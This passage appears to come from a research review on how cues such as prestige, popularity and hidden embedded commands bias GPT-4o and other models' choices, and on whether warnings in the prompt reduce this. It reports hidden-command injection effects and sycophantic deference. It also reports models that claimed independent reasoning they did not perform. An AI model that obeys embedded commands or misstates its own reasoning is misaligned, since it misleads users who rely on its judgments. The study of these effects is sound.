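Tang and colleagues added such a warning to GPT-4o's instructions. They told the model to form its own view before considering popular opinion, to check claims by experts, and not to give too much weight to brands or prestige. They also warned it about list order, embedded commands and irrelevant details. The table shows how much each cue changed accuracy, in percentage points.

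| Task and cue | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Papers: prestigious backing | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Papers: popularity | −8.0 | −4.5 |
| Papers: hidden command | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Products: invented "super brand" | −8.5 | −4.5 |
| Products: popularity | −19.5 | −8.5 |
| Products: hidden command | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| Applicants: endorsement | −8.5 | −2.0 |
| Applicants: famous university and employer | −10.0 | −1.0 |
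| Applicants: hidden command | −20.5 | +0.5 |

The average loss fell from 11.5 points to 3.0, or from 10.8 to 4.0 excluding the hidden commands. The exact sizes are uncertain, since the loss from hidden commands in the shop is 12.5 points here but 8.5 in the main experiment. Still, accuracy improved in all nine tests. GPT-4o could evidently still find the best option with the cue present, so the cue had not simply made the task too hard.

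Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models, which reduced bias by up to 19% on preferences and 14% on factual questions. Asking the models to check their own reasoning reduced it by up to 10% on preferences and 16% on factual questions, and was especially effective for reasoning models. These are the largest reductions, so typical ones were smaller.

However, a warning may only teach the model to discount every cue. Tang's warning lists most of the cues in the test, and every cue favored a weaker option, so a model that rejected any applicant with an endorsement would do very well. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which the endorsed applicant is better in half of the tasks and worse in the other half.

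| Response to the endorsement | Picks the endorsed applicant when better | Picks the endorsed applicant when worse | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors it | 95% | 35% | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| Ignores it | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Penalizes it | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

On a test where only the worse applicants are endorsed, these models would score 65%, 85% and 95%, so the one that penalizes endorsements would look best. Across both kinds of task, they score 80%, 85% and 82.5%, and the one that ignores endorsements is best. Tang's experiment cannot show whether the warning made GPT-4o ignore the cues or penalize them.

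Related tests make the reply plausible. The prompts against sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues tested also made models less responsive to helpful information, and asking for reflection in Qu's experiment reduced good revisions as well as bad ones. But the reply does not undermine the claim that GPT-4o can compare the options, because even a model that discounts every cue has to find the best applicant from the rest of the file. It is still unproven that the model can judge which cues deserve weight. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning when the cue is on the better option, and when the prompt describes the cue's source as reliable.

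A warning that fails to remove the bias is harder to interpret. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but the order still biased all eight decision models. The models may have been able to compare the answers but unable to follow the instruction. A model's own account of its reasoning is not conclusive evidence either. In case studies from *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), a model not yet trained against bias reasoned correctly and then deferred to an authority, while models trained by imitation claimed to be independent but did no analysis.
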